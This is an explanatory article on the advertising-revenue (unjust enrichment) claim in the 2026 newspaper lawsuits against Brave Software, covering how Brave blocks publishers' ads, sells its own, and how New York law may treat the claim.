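# The claim to Brave's advertising revenue in the 2026 newspaper lawsuits

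## The two lawsuits and the count about advertising

Brave Software is a San Francisco company that makes the Brave web browser and the search engine Brave Search. Its browser blocks advertisements on the web pages people visit, and the company earns money by selling its own advertising. On 2 November 2026, The New York Times and three other American newspapers sued Brave in federal court in Manhattan. They mainly accuse Brave of scraping their articles (collecting them with automated software) and selling the text to artificial intelligence companies. Each of the two lawsuits also includes a claim about advertising, under the New York law of unjust enrichment. In such a claim, the plaintiff argues that the defendant gained a benefit at the plaintiff's expense and that it would be unfair for the defendant to keep it. Here the benefit is the advertising revenue Brave earned while its browser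 was blocking the newspapers' ads.

### Who sued, and where

The New York Times Company sued Brave in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. The companies that publish the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News brought their own suit in the same court hours later, according to *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives these publishers' formal names as Daily News, LP; Chicago Tribune Company, LLC; and Orlando Sentinel Communications Company, LLC. The Times's case is 26-cv-9549, and the other publishers' case is 26-cv-9554. Brave is the only defendant in both cases. The AI companies that allegedly bought the text, including Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, are not parties.

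*New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers* (Rijo, 2026), written for the marketing news site PPC Land, gives the fullest account of the two filings. Steven Lieberman, of the Washington law firm Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck, signed both. They share most of their language, including a comparison of Brave to a burglar and to a "fence" who resells stolen goods. Both sets of plaintiffs want a jury trial.

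The Times claims more than 10 million registered copyrighted works. The other three register their copyrights by newspaper issue and count over 2 million articles between them, more than half from the Chicago Tribune. These three are also among the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, in a consolidated case where both sides asked for summary judgment in September 2026.

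### The five counts

A civil lawsuit in a federal court begins with a complaint. In it the plaintiff sets out the facts it alleges, the legal wrongs it thinks those facts amount to, and what it wants the court to do. At that stage nobody has proved anything. Each separately stated legal claim in a complaint is a count, and a count can succeed or fail apart from the others. Rijo reports that the Times and the three other papers plead the same five:

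1. Direct copyright infringement: Brave allegedly copied the papers' articles to build its search index, then delivered further copies through its AI answer service (Ask Brave), its browser and its API, the interface through which other companies' software queries the index.
2. Contributory copyright infringement: Brave allegedly encouraged its users and its AI customers to infringe, and supplied them with the means.
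3. Vicarious copyright infringement: Brave allegedly controls the products through which others infringe, and profits from each API response.
4. Circumvention: under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, the papers object to a browser setting that gets readers past paywalls.
5. Unjust enrichment: under New York law, the papers claim the money Brave made by blocking their ads and selling its own.

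Reports conflict on whether the Times pleads the fifth count, unjust enrichment. Stanciuc lists all five claims for the three papers but writes that the Times filed "its own copyright and DMCA claims", without mentioning unjust enrichment. Rijo gives the same five counts for both complaints and attributes the key sentence of the fifth to both. The difference probably arises because Stanciuc, who had reviewed the three papers' complaint, took the description of the Times's claims from MLex, a legal news service, while Rijo quotes from both complaints. A short secondhand phrase is weak evidence that a count is missing, so all four newspapers probably make the advertising claim.

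### What the papers say in the fifth count

The conduct at issue is ad substitution, in which Brave blocks a publisher's ads while earning money from other ads that it shows to the same reader. The count, as Rijo describes it, does not depend on where Brave's own ads appear. It is therefore broader than some coverage implies by referring to Brave "replacing" ads, which can suggest that a new ad appears in the same space as the newspaper's blocked ad.

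The papers want the advertising revenue that Brave earned while blocking their ads. This is restitution, which makes a defendant give up a gain, rather than damages, which compensate a plaintiff for a loss. The papers also ask for a court order to stop all the conduct they complain of in the case.

This count stands apart because the plaintiffs state in both complaints, as quoted by Rijo, that it "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of their content. If that is right, the papers would not need to show for this count that Brave's crawler visited their sites or that Brave sold any of their journalism, and the millions of registered works would be irrelevant. The claim would depend on how many people read these newspapers in Brave's browser and how much Brave earned from them.

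The newspapers say they lose advertising money in two ways. Katz (2026), in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*, describes the publishers' argument that the sale of their journalism to AI companies may cut into their subscription, advertising and licensing revenue. That loss depends on copying, and it occurs when someone gets the news from an AI answer instead of opening the newspaper's page. The fifth count concerns a loss that doesn't depend on copying, which occurs when people open the page in a browser that stops the ads from loading.

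The quoted sentence deserves little weight by itself, because it is the plaintiffs' own description of their claim, and a judge may disagree with it after looking at the facts they would have to prove. It does show how the papers intend to argue the count, and it commits them to the theory that the wrong lies in the handling of the ads.

The plaintiffs have not emphasized the advertising claim in public. Lieberman's statement to the press was entirely about AI companies buying stolen reporting "secondhand". Graham James, a Times spokesperson, said Brave had ignored the company's repeated requests to stop using its journalism. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* leads with the sale of text. Rijo, writing for people who buy and sell advertising, is unusual in telling readers to pay most attention to the fifth count.

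### Why plead a claim that can outlive the main one

The federal rules allow a plaintiff to bring as many claims as it has, even if they are inconsistent. An obvious reason to do so here is that the three copyright counts share a weak point. Brave's likely defence to all of them is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Contributory and vicarious infringement both require that somebody infringed directly, so if a court found that all the copying was fair use, all three counts would fail. Fair use would not be a defence to a claim that really was about something other than copyright infringement.

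A count can also fail long before trial. A defendant may file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives no remedy even if every fact alleged in the complaint is true. The judge decides this without hearing witnesses and rules on each count separately, so a motion can remove part of a case and leave the rest.

This happened to an unjust enrichment claim in the same Manhattan court. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed two of the digital publisher Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported. He dismissed a DMCA claim because instructions asking bots not to scrape a website did not qualify as a technical lock. The other claim was that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training models on Ziff Davis's copyrighted works. Stein held that the federal Copyright Act preempted this claim,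 meaning that it displaced a state-law claim covering the same ground.

Stein also presides over the consolidated OpenAI litigation in which the Daily News, the Tribune and the Sentinel are plaintiffs, so those papers almost certainly know about the decision. The sentence about not depending on copying is probably there because of rulings like this one. Ziff Davis asked for the gains from copying, while the newspapers ask for the gains from blocking ads, in wording that tracks the acts copyright law covers.

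Separating the fifth count from the copyright counts can make it harder to keep in federal court, however. Unjust enrichment is a state-law claim, and a federal court needs a basis for hearing it. One basis is that the claim belongs to the same case or controversy as a federal claim. The more the papers insist that the fifth count has nothing to do with copying, the more easily Brave can reply that it is a different dispute. A judge who dismisses all the federal counts early can also decline to keep a state claim that came in on this basis, and the papers would then have to start again in a state court.

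The other basis is that the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The Times can probably meet that test, since it is a New York corporation suing a Delaware company with its head office in California. The other three publishers are a limited partnership and two limited liability companies, so whether they meet it depends on the citizenship of their partners and members. These questions could affect which court decides the claim, but they don't defeat it on its merits.

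If the fifth count survives a motion to dismiss, the case would move to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents. Brave's advertising accounts would plainly be relevant. This would help the papers even before trial, because Brave would have to consider the disclosure when deciding whether to settle.

### News Corp's case against Brave, without an advertising count

Brave had already been in court with another newspaper owner. On 27 February 2025 News Corp, the parent company of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, sent Brave a letter demanding that it stop using their articles. Brave sued first, in San Francisco, according to Reuters' *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival* (2025). Brave Software (2025) asked for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on the parties' rights before anyone has won damages. It wanted the court to declare that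 it had not infringed News Corp's copyrights, that News Corp was misusing them, and that Brave had broken no contract.

The two sides dropped that case at an early stage, in June 2025, without prejudice, which left Brave free to sue again (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Brave Software, News Corp. voluntarily dismiss case*, 2025). Brave did sue again on 19 May 2026, after about a year of failed licensing talks. It wanted an order that its indexing and summaries were fair use (Bloomberg Law, *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims*, 2026). It also accused News Corp of trying to "bully Brave out of the market" for the benefit of larger companies such as Google (Tani, *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*, 2026).

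On 21 July 2026, in News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026), its subsidiaries Dow Jones and NYP Holdings countersued Brave on two counts of copyright infringement. One concerned the copying of articles into the index behind Brave's products for business customers, and the other concerned the text those customers received. The subsidiaries sought up to $150,000 for each infringement, as well as their actual losses and Brave's profits. News Corp therefore also sought Brave's gains, but only those from infringing its copyrights, chiefly through sales of data to AI companies, and it made no claim to advertising revenue.

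News Corp knew about the ads. In the same filing, it recounts that in January 2016 Brave announced a plan to replace the ads on publishers' pages with ads that Brave would sell. Seventeen newspaper publishers sent Brave a joint letter of protest that April. The signers included the Times, Dow Jones and Tribune Publishing, which then owned the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel. David Chavern, who led the publishers' trade association, told Poynter (2016) that the plan was like taking ten dollars out of someone's pocket and giving back five. News Corp uses the episode only as background and adds that, as far as it knows, Brave no longer runs the scheme.

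The missing count may not mean much, because News Corp was answering a lawsuit that Brave had framed around search and AI, and it limited its counterclaims to Brave's business products. News Corp gives no reason for leaving the ads out. Its account suggests, however, that the newspapers in New York cannot simply revive the 2016 complaint. If Brave has stopped putting its own ads into publishers' pages, the fifth count has to rest on the ads Brave sells elsewhere.

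The California case is now over. Katz (2026), in *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*, reported on 4 December that the two companies had agreed to dismiss all their claims and counterclaims, this time with prejudice, so neither can bring them again. They did not disclose the terms. The case ended before Judge Jon Tigar decided whether Brave's copying was fair use, so there is no California ruling that could help or hurt the four newspapers in New York.

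### Where the New York cases stand

The newspapers' two suits were still pending when News Corp and Brave ended their dispute. Brave had not answered either complaint in court when Rijo wrote on 3 November, and Bot Mutiny noted that Brave did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

A defendant in a federal case normally has 21 days to respond after the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint. If it agrees to skip formal delivery, as companies often do, it has 60 days from the plaintiff's request. A request sent in early November would put Brave's deadline in early January 2027. Brave could then answer the allegations one by one or move to dismiss some or all of the counts. Because there are two cases, two judges could reach different results on the same advertising claim, unless the court treats the cases as related and gives both to one judge.

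Brave's arguments against News Corp offer some guide to its defence on the copyright counts. According to Stempel (2026), Brave argued that making articles searchable and showing users snippets and "high-level summaries" of them are fair use. That argument covers Brave's use of text, so Brave will need a different one for its advertising revenue.

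## How Brave blocks publishers' ads and sells its own

Brave blocks newspapers' ads in one part of its browser and sells its own ads in others. The fifth count depends on a connection between the blocking and the sales, since the papers are claiming the revenue from Brave's ads because Brave blocks theirs.

### What happens when a reader opens an article

When a reader opens a newspaper article on the web, the newspaper's server sends the browser a file with the text and instructions to fetch everything else the page needs, such as photographs, fonts and scripts (small programs that run inside the page). Some of those items come from the newspaper's own site, but the ads mostly come from elsewhere. In an ordinary browser, a script from an advertising company finds an advertiser for each ad space on the page, often through an auction lasting a fraction of a second, and loads the winning ad.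 The newspaper typically earns money when the ad appears.

In Brave, a page load goes like this:

1. The reader clicks a link, and the browser requests the article from the newspaper's server. The server sends it, just as it would to someone using Chrome.
2. The browser works through the page's instructions. Before it fetches an item, it compares the item's address with filter lists, which are long sets of rules describing the addresses that ads and trackers come from. Brave starts with lists from the EasyList, EasyPrivacy and uBlock Origin projects, on which many other ad blockers also rely, and adds lists of its own.
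3. If an address matches a rule and belongs to a different site from the page, the browser does not send the request. The advertising company never hears from the reader's device, so it has no ad view to charge for.
4. The browser hides parts of the page connected with the missing ads, such as empty boxes. Developers call this cosmetic filtering.
5. The reader sees the article without those ads.

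Brave does all of its ad blocking on the reader's device, after the newspaper has delivered the article. The blocking doesn't involve Brave's search index or the crawler that feeds it, which is consistent with the papers' statement that the fifth count does not depend on copying.

Brave calls the feature Shields and turns it on by default for every site. Brave's help page *How do I use Shields while browsing?* explains how to turn it off for a single site, after which that site's ads load normally. A panel in the address bar shows how many items the browser has blocked. Most people who install Brave probably want fewer ads, but they never have to decide whether to block the Times's ads in particular.

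The blocking can also stop scripts that count visits, so a newspaper may not know how many of its readers use Brave. PPC Land reported Dustin Cha's complaint about the blocked scripts in a 2026 article on Brave's business model. Cha has a commercial interest in the problem because his company, Ad-Shield, sells publishers tools for recovering revenue lost to ad blockers.

### Ads that Brave leaves alone

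Brave's default setting does not block every ad. Since version 1.30 of the browser, it has applied filter lists only to third-party requests, which go to a different site from the page, and not to first-party requests, which go to the same site. Peter Snyder, Brave's director of privacy, described the change in September 2021 using the example of a page at cats.com, where a file from food.cats.com is first-party and one from dogs.com is third-party. The default setting still blocks some first-party items that Brave considers harmful or unwanted. An optional "aggressive" setting applies the lists to both kinds of request.

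Snyder argued that blocking a site's requests to itself protects little privacy, because the site already knows the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Snyder's other reason was that blocking them can break the page, and people then tend to turn Shields off for that site and forget to turn it back on. Anyone can check how Brave treats these requests on its *Network Requests* test page, which has an image whose address matches a blocking rule. Under the standard setting, the image should appear when it comes from the page's own site and disappear when it comes from another.

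A newspaper could therefore get most ads past the default setting by serving them from its own site. In *Introducing Sponsored Images in Brave*, Brave confirmed that it does not block sponsorships served this way. Brave can therefore argue that it blocks tracking, and that newspapers can still advertise to its users without tracking them.

Brave acknowledged limits to this argument in the same post. It said that nearly all online ads rely on tracking, so blocking trackers "effectively blocks most online ads". Brave also blocks ads that a site sells directly, even when the site fully controls their content, if another company's system delivers them. For example, if a newspaper sold ads to a car maker and ran them through Google's ad server, Brave users would probably not see them.

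Brave's content blocker allows Brave's own ads. The technology site gHacks pointed out in *Better understanding Brave Browser's content blocker* that the standard setting lets Brave Search ads through because they involve no third party. Brave also describes the ads on its new-tab page as first-party. The same rule applies to everyone, but Brave can easily comply because it owns both the browser and the search engine, while newspapers mostly depend on other companies' advertising systems.

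### Where Brave's own ads appear

Brave sells four kinds of ad, which it describes to advertisers in Brave's *An ad for every moment*:

| Product | Where it appears | Who sees it | How the advertiser pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ads | Top of the results page in Brave Search | People who search there | Price on request |
| New-tab takeovers | Full-screen background of a new tab | All users by default | Flat rate by country |
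| Newsfeed ads | Among the articles in Brave News, a feed on the new-tab page | All users of the feed, in English and Japanese | Per thousand views |
| Notification ads | A small pop-up over whatever is on the screen | Only users who have opted in | Per thousand views or per click |

Notification ads are the only kind that users must choose to receive. When Brave previewed them in early 2019, it promised that Brave Ads, as part of its rewards programme, would always be opt-in. It later added new-tab ads that everyone sees unless they turn them off. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, found sponsored images on the new-tab page straight away after a fresh install in May. Brave shows one for every three new tabs. Brave's *What are New Tab Page Sponsored Images?* explains how to switch them off and notes that some promote the company's own products, so not every image brings in money from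 an outside advertiser.

In a March 2026 AdExchanger interview, *Why Ad-Blocking Browser Brave Introduced Its Own Ads*, Brave's chief of ads, Jean-Paul Schmetz, said that the company chooses search ads using only the query and the user's country, and new-tab ads using only the country. By his account, reading the Times doesn't affect which of these ads a person sees. Brave Search also works in other browsers, so some people see its ads in Chrome or Safari, where Brave doesn't block the newspapers' ads.

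Notification ads come much closer to the newspapers' pages. In the 2019 preview, Brave explained that the browser downloads a catalogue of ads for the user's region and language. As the user browses, it matches an ad to keywords in the page and shows it when it calculates that the ad will not be disruptive. The matching happens on the device, so Brave does not receive the user's browsing history. Brave's 2022 media kit showed advertisers a notification in the bottom right corner of a Windows screen.

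The words of a newspaper article could thus help select the ad that pops up over it, while the browser blocks the newspaper's own ads. Brave still lets advertisers choose topics for their notification ads, but it does not explain on its sales page how the browser now assigns those topics. Brave says it serves these ads "over content at the browser level, not on web pages".

Matthew Butterick, a programmer whose own website carries no ads, called that distinction hair-splitting in Practical Typography's *The cowardice of Brave* (2019). He conceded that Brave does not insert banners into the page, but argued that a reader who sees a page and an ad together will naturally connect them. That reasonably describes how a notification looks to a reader, but it applies much less well to a new-tab image, which appears before the person has gone to any site, or to an ad above a list of search results.

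### Who receives the money

Advertisers pay Brave. When a member of Brave Rewards, an optional programme, sees an eligible ad, Brave gives that person 70% of the revenue and keeps 30%. It pays members in Basic Attention Token (BAT), a cryptocurrency it created. In a 2026 disclosure about the token, Brave stated that it buys the tokens for these payments with advertisers' dollars or other ordinary currency.

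People who have not joined Rewards receive nothing. Brave therefore keeps three dollars of every ten spent on new-tab ads that members see, and all ten when other users see them. Any calculation of what Brave kept depends on the number of members, which is not public. In its report on Brave's July 2026 traffic, PPC Land noted that the company had not disclosed how many of its 122.55 million monthly users had opted in. Brave has referred to "tens of millions" of Rewards users, but in a passage about the programme's growth since 2016, so the figure may include people who no longer take part.

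The token disclosure also names Brave Software International SEZC, a Cayman Islands company, as the operator of the Rewards services. The newspapers have sued only Brave Software, Inc., which could argue that some of the advertising money went to a company that is not in the case. The newspapers would presumably answer that the two companies belong to the same business.

Brave does not automatically give any of the revenue to the publisher whose article someone was reading. A website can register with Brave as a "verified creator" and accept tokens that users decide to give it. Brave counted more than 1.5 million such creators in 2025 and over 2 million by July 2026. Registering does not guarantee income. In Butterick's example, someone who spends 99 hours on one site and one hour on another can send every token to the second site or keep them all.

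### Blocking, in-page replacement and substitution

People use "replacing ads" for two different practices, both distinct from ad blocking, which only removes ads. For example, a Firefox user who installs uBlock Origin stops the Times's ads from loading, and the makers of uBlock Origin do not sell that person other ads.

In-page ad replacement means removing a publisher's ad and putting another in the same space. For example, a reader of a Times article would see an ad sold by Brave at the top of the page, where the Times had intended to show one of its own. Ad substitution, the practice at issue in the fifth count, is broader because the other ads can appear anywhere. If Brave blocks the ads on a Times article and then shows the reader a sponsored image in the next new tab, that is ad substitution without in-page replacement.

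Brave's own documents show that it blocks ads and practises ad substitution in this broad sense. They also indicate that it does not replace ads within the page. Brave wrote in 2019 that its ads "do not replace ads on websites", and all four products it now sells appear outside publishers' ad spaces. A company facing a lawsuit has an interest in describing its products this way, but Brave made the 2019 statement years before the newspapers sued, and Butterick, a hostile critic, agreed with it on this technical point.

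The ads Brave sells don't fill the spaces left by the ones it blocks on the newspapers' pages, though Rijo's phrase "replacing ads" could suggest that they do. If they did, the papers could easily connect their loss with Brave's gain, because the same reader would have seen Brave's ad instead of theirs. As it is, they have to make the connection some other way.

### The 2016 plan and the newspapers' letter

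Brendan Eich, who created JavaScript and co-founded Mozilla, which makes Firefox, launched a preview of Brave in January 2016. Brave originally planned to strip most ads and all tracking from websites and fill the empty slots with ads it sold, according to CIO's *U.S. newspapers threaten to sue Brave browser maker over ad-blocking scheme*. Publishers would get 55% of the revenue, and users, Brave and its advertising partners would get 15% each. Users could keep their share, in Bitcoin, or pass it on to their favourite sites.

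Under the 2016 terms, 55 cents of every dollar an advertiser spent would have gone to the site where the ad appeared. The papers objected because nobody had asked them and because they expected to lose more than they got back. Brave now removes things from publishers' pages without adding anything, but it no longer sets aside a fixed share for publishers, so the present arrangement offers them less money.

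In the joint letter of April 2016, lawyers for the 17 newspaper publishers told Brave to drop the plan. They wrote that using the publishers' content to sell Brave's advertising was "indistinguishable" from stealing the content and publishing it on Brave's own website. They threatened claims for copyright infringement, with damages of up to $150,000 per work, and listed misappropriation, unfair competition, breach of contract and unauthorized access to the publishers' websites. The passages CIO quoted do not mention unjust enrichment by name, although the lawyers reserved "other causes of action".

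The letter also cited Brave's sales material as evidence against it. As quoted in Motherboard's *Newspaper Publishers Fire Off a Cease and Desist Letter to Ad-Blocking Browser*, Brave had told advertisers that it could "provide access to all of the top publishers through a single channel" and had offered them first access to the "premium placements" its users browsed. Brave was then selling space on the newspapers' pages as if it owned them. Its current sales page instead offers advertisers space in Brave's own search results, new tabs and news feed, along with the notifications. That makes it harder for the newspapers to argue that Brave still markets their pages.

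Brave replied that the papers had "fundamentally misunderstood" it. It argued that a browser does not republish content but only assembles a page on the device of the person who requested it, and so may "block, rearrange, mash-up and otherwise make use of any content from any source". It compared itself to the Reader mode in Apple's Safari, which strips a page down to its text, and to screen readers for blind people. It called the letter "the first shot in a war on all ad-blockers", and pointed out that publishers had been losing money to ad blockers long before Brave existed. Poynter reported that Brave also defended blocking as a security measure, citing cases in which outsiders had spread malicious software through ads on the Times's and the BBC's websites.

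These comparisons support removing ads better than they support selling new ones. Safari's Reader mode also hides ads, but Apple does not replace them with its own. David Chavern of the Newspaper Association of America, the publishers' trade group, made a similar point when Poynter showed him Brave's statement. He said it was "false on its face" that the dispute was about all ad blockers. He said the papers objected to a company that blocked their ads and inserted others.

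### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

The association also complained that spring to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The complaint covered much more than Brave. It asked the agency to act against software that gets readers past paywalls, for example by stopping a newspaper from recognising someone who has used up the month's free articles. It also asked for a ban on "ad substitution".

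The association used that term for something closer to in-page replacement than to the broad practice now at issue. It argued that companies deceived consumers by promising "higher quality" ads without explaining what that meant or disclosing that they made money from the new ads. It also worried that readers would mistake replacement ads for "the editorial voice of publishers". That confusion is plausible when an outside ad appears in the middle of a newspaper's page, but unlikely when the ad fills a new tab. The association also said that services such as Brave and Flattr, which let people pay websites small sums instead of seeing ads, falsely implied that the payments would make up for the lost advertising.

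The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed most of this. It mainly argued that people should control what their computers do with a page once they have received it, including hiding images or displaying the text in purple. If a reader asks for software that changes pages and understands what it does, the EFF thought the law should protect that choice, and that concern for a publisher's editorial voice did not justify overriding it. The group also feared that rules against evading paywalls would cover privacy tools such as the Tor network and its own Privacy Badger, which blocks trackers.

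The EFF's defence depended on users' consent, however. It accepted that a browser plugin that altered pages in ways users did not understand or agree to could be as abusive as an ad network that secretly collected their data, and it wanted the FTC to pursue practices that really deceived people. Its post dealt mainly with the relationship between users and their software, and much less with whether a company that sells such software owes publishers anything, which is the issue in the fifth count. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint.

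### What became of the plan

It is unclear whether Brave ever put the 2016 plan into general use. When the newspapers sent their letter, Poynter could not tell whether people testing the browser were seeing replacement ads yet. That September, Brave introduced Brave Payments, which paid publishers with users' money instead of advertisers'. Users could send small sums in Bitcoin to the sites they visited most, as Eich explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Can Brave's Bitcoin Payment Platform Save Online Publishing?*. In 2017 Brave began selling its BAT token to the public, and its payment system developed into Brave Rewards.

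Brave still planned to put ads on publishers' pages, but only with the publishers' agreement, which would have met the main complaint in the 2016 letter. In the 2019 preview of notification ads, the company announced that "publisher-integrated ads" would follow later that year, in partnership with publishers who had registered with it. Those publishers would get 70% of the revenue, up from 55%, and users and Brave would get 15% each.

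The launch was evidently delayed. When Brave had about 800 advertisers, Luke Mulks, its vice president of business operations, said in AdExchanger's *Brave Software Prepares For Its Next Challenge* that the company had not yet "crossed the threshold" into placing ads on publishers' pages. He still expected it to do so at some point and to give publishers a "sizable" share. Schmetz's March 2026 interview covered search ads, new-tab ads and notifications, but not ads inside publishers' pages.

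Brave's latest plan, *BAT Roadmap 4.0*, published in July 2026, proposes a payment card, a new digital wallet and a system for paying registered creators when AI products use their work. Its closest equivalent to publisher-integrated ads is a software kit that would let app developers show Brave's ads in their own apps. Brave also intends to begin phasing out notification ads by the end of 2026 and increasingly use notifications to tell Rewards members about offers from participating brands. Phasing out the ads would not affect a claim to money Brave has already earned, but over time it would remove the product that gives the newspapers their closest link between an article and one of Brave's ads.

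## Was Brave enriched at the newspapers' expense?

To win on the fifth count, the newspapers must show that Brave gained a benefit, that the benefit came at their expense, and that it would be "against equity and good conscience" for Brave to keep it. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, has used this test repeatedly, and a federal judge applying New York law has to follow it.

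In *Mandarin Trading Ltd. v. Guy Wildenstein*, Judge Jones applied the test in 2011 to the sale of a Gauguin landscape. Mandarin Trading bought the painting as an investment for $11.3 million, after seeing a letter in which the art expert Guy Wildenstein valued it at $15 million to $17 million. Mandarin later tried to resell it at Christie's, but no bid exceeded the reserve price. The letter had not disclosed that Wildenstein had an interest in the painting, and Mandarin alleged that $8.8 million of the purchase money ended up in his bank account.

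The court unanimously dismissed Mandarin's claim even though, by Mandarin's account, most of its money had reached the defendant. Wildenstein had addressed the letter to someone else, and Mandarin had not alleged any relationship with Wildenstein, or even that Wildenstein knew Mandarin existed. So the newspapers can't succeed just by showing that they lost money and that Brave made some. They have to link the loss to the gain, show a close enough connection with Brave, and satisfy the third part of the test, fairness.

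### What Brave gained

Brave earns money from advertising, so the newspapers should have little trouble showing that it gained something. It is harder to say which gain they can claim. As Rijo describes the count, they want the ad revenue Brave earned while blocking their ads. Some of Brave's revenue doesn't fit that description, such as money from search ads shown to Chrome users. Brave would also say that the 70% it passes on to Rewards members did not enrich it.

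The Daily News complaint puts Brave's earnings from copying and reselling journalism at over $100 million, according to Bot Mutiny. That figure is for the sale of text, so it does not measure the benefit claimed in the fifth count.

Brave may also have gained users by blocking publishers' ads. Dustin Cha of Ad-Shield argues, as PPC Land reported, that Brave attracts users this way and then earns revenue by showing them its own ads. The newspapers will probably need this argument, because Brave earns nothing directly from blocking their ads.

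Brave can't defeat the claim merely by pointing out that it never asked the newspapers for anything. In 2014 the First Department, the state appeals court for Manhattan and the Bronx, held that a plaintiff need not show that it provided the benefit at the defendant's request, according to New York Appellate Digest's *No Need to Allege “the Benefit Was Conferred at the Behest of the Defendant”* (2014). A request would help prove a connection between the parties, but a plaintiff can prove one in other ways.

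### From the newspapers' loss to Brave's gain

The reasoning behind the newspapers' claim has four steps:

1. The newspapers' articles draw a reader to the page.
2. Brave removes the ads that would have earned the newspapers money from that reader.
3. Brave sells the reader's attention to its own advertisers.
4. Brave's gain is therefore the newspapers' loss.

The newspapers clearly draw readers. The Times reports between 50 and 100 million users a week, according to Rijo, and its complaint also covers its sports site, The Athletic, and product review site, Wirecutter. Brave can object that these readers mostly see its ads when they aren't reading the newspapers. Someone who opens a new tab to check the weather may see a sponsored image whether or not they have read a newspaper that day. The newspapers can reply that people only want a browser because there are websites worth visiting, including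 theirs. This is true, but phone makers and internet providers also profit from people's wish to read the web, and they don't owe the Times a share of their income for that. The newspapers have a better case for notification ads, which can appear while the article is on the screen. Brave's 2019 design also used the article's text to help select these ads.

The newspapers might make a similar argument about search ads, but it would depend on copying, and this count supposedly does not. A person who searches for a news event sees an ad above results that include the Times's story, and the story helps make those results worth reading. Brave can list the story because its crawler copied the page for its index.

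The removal of the ads is the easiest step to prove. Brave selects the filter lists and turns blocking on by default. Its best objection is that the reader removes the ads by choosing a browser known for blocking them. Both the reader and Brave contribute to the removal, but a court would probably accept that Brave's software causes the loss of the ads it blocks.

The newspapers lost some revenue, but possibly less than the number of blocked ads suggests. The Times has more than 13 million subscribers, and those who use Brave still pay for their subscriptions. Nonsubscribers stopped by the paywall would not have stayed to see many ads.

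Brave has a stronger objection to the idea that it sells attention belonging to the newspapers. A newspaper has a reader's attention while its page is open, and Brave mostly sells ads that appear at other times. Seeing one ad also doesn't stop a reader from seeing another. If Brave didn't block the ad, someone who saw a sponsored image in a new tab could still see a car ad in the Times a minute later.

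The newspapers can answer that Brave's blocking makes its own ads more valuable. If a browser removes most of the ads on the web, the few left are presumably more noticeable, and advertisers may pay more for them. Companies that want to reach people who block ads also can't easily do so through a newspaper, and might buy from Brave instead. PPC Land made part of this point, noting that some of Brave's ads pop up over the sites of publishers who cannot reach the same people with conventional advertising. Either effect would link Brave's revenue to its blocking, but to prove it the newspapers would need evidence about Brave's prices and customers, which they could get only in discovery.

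The last step, from the newspapers' loss to Brave's gain, is the weakest. The newspapers lose revenue from their advertisers, while Brave is paid by different advertisers. The loss comes from Brave's ad blocking, since the newspapers would be no better off if Brave stopped selling ads but kept blocking theirs. Brave's gain comes, at least immediately, from selling ads. If it stopped blocking but kept selling, the newspapers would recover their lost revenue and Brave would still earn money from everyone who kept using the browser.

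The newspapers' best reply is that many people chose Brave because it blocks ads and would stop using it if it didn't. Brave would then have a smaller audience to sell to advertisers.

But if Brave stopped blocking ads on only these four newspapers' sites, hardly any users would leave, and its ad revenue would stay almost the same. Brave's gain seems to depend on blocking ads across the web, with very little of it due to blocking these plaintiffs' ads.

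The newspapers could respond that this reasoning would defeat every publisher's claim. Brave could then keep money it had gained at the expense of publishers as a group, because no single publisher made much difference. That objection is fair, and a court could meet it by giving each publisher a small share. But these four newspapers are suing only for themselves, so they could still claim only a small part of Brave's revenue.

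The newspapers would not have to match their loss with Brave's gain if "at the plaintiff's expense" could mean "from the use of something that belongs to the plaintiff". If someone rents out a neighbour's empty driveway while the neighbour is at work, the neighbour loses nothing, but the money still comes from using the neighbour's property. To argue this way, the newspapers would have to identify something of theirs that Brave used. Copyright covers the text of their articles, but they have said that this count does not depend on copying it. Their readers' attention belongs to the readers. The Ninth Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied California law and found no property right in the copy of a website that appears on a reader's screen. The newspapers therefore probably have to rely on the advertising they lost.

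### Four cases that test the link

Blocking ads is separate from selling them, and some software does only one. Comparing such software with Brave helps show what the newspapers need to prove.

| Case | Does it cost the newspapers ad money? | Does its maker earn ad money? |
|---|---|---|
| A free blocker that sells no ads | Yes | No |
| A browser that sells ads but blocks none | No | Yes |
| Brave, when the reader would otherwise see the newspapers' ads | Yes | Yes |
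| Brave, when the reader would otherwise use another blocker | No | Yes |

A reader who uses the free blocker uBlock Origin probably costs the Times about as much as one who uses Brave. But uBlock Origin's makers have no ad revenue to give up, so a claim like the fifth count would fail against them for lack of enrichment. The newspapers therefore can't use the count to attack ad blocking itself.

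If the newspapers' theory works against Brave, it should work at least as well against an ad blocker that charges its users a fee, because the maker of a paid blocker earns money directly for removing ads, while Brave earns its money from advertisers. A judge might hesitate to accept a theory so broad, although the newspapers could say that they object only to companies that block ads and sell their own.

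A browser could show the same sponsored images as Brave without blocking ads or anything else on websites. It would earn money from people who read the Times, but the Times would lose only whatever revenue it lost to ordinary competition for advertisers. So earning money by showing ads to a newspaper's readers does not by itself mean the gain comes at the newspaper's expense.

Brave both blocks ads and sells its own, but that helps the newspapers' claim only if the blocking increases Brave's ad revenue. On their theory, the relevant gain is the difference between what Brave earned and what it would have earned with the same ads and no blocking. That difference could be large if most of Brave's users came for the blocking.

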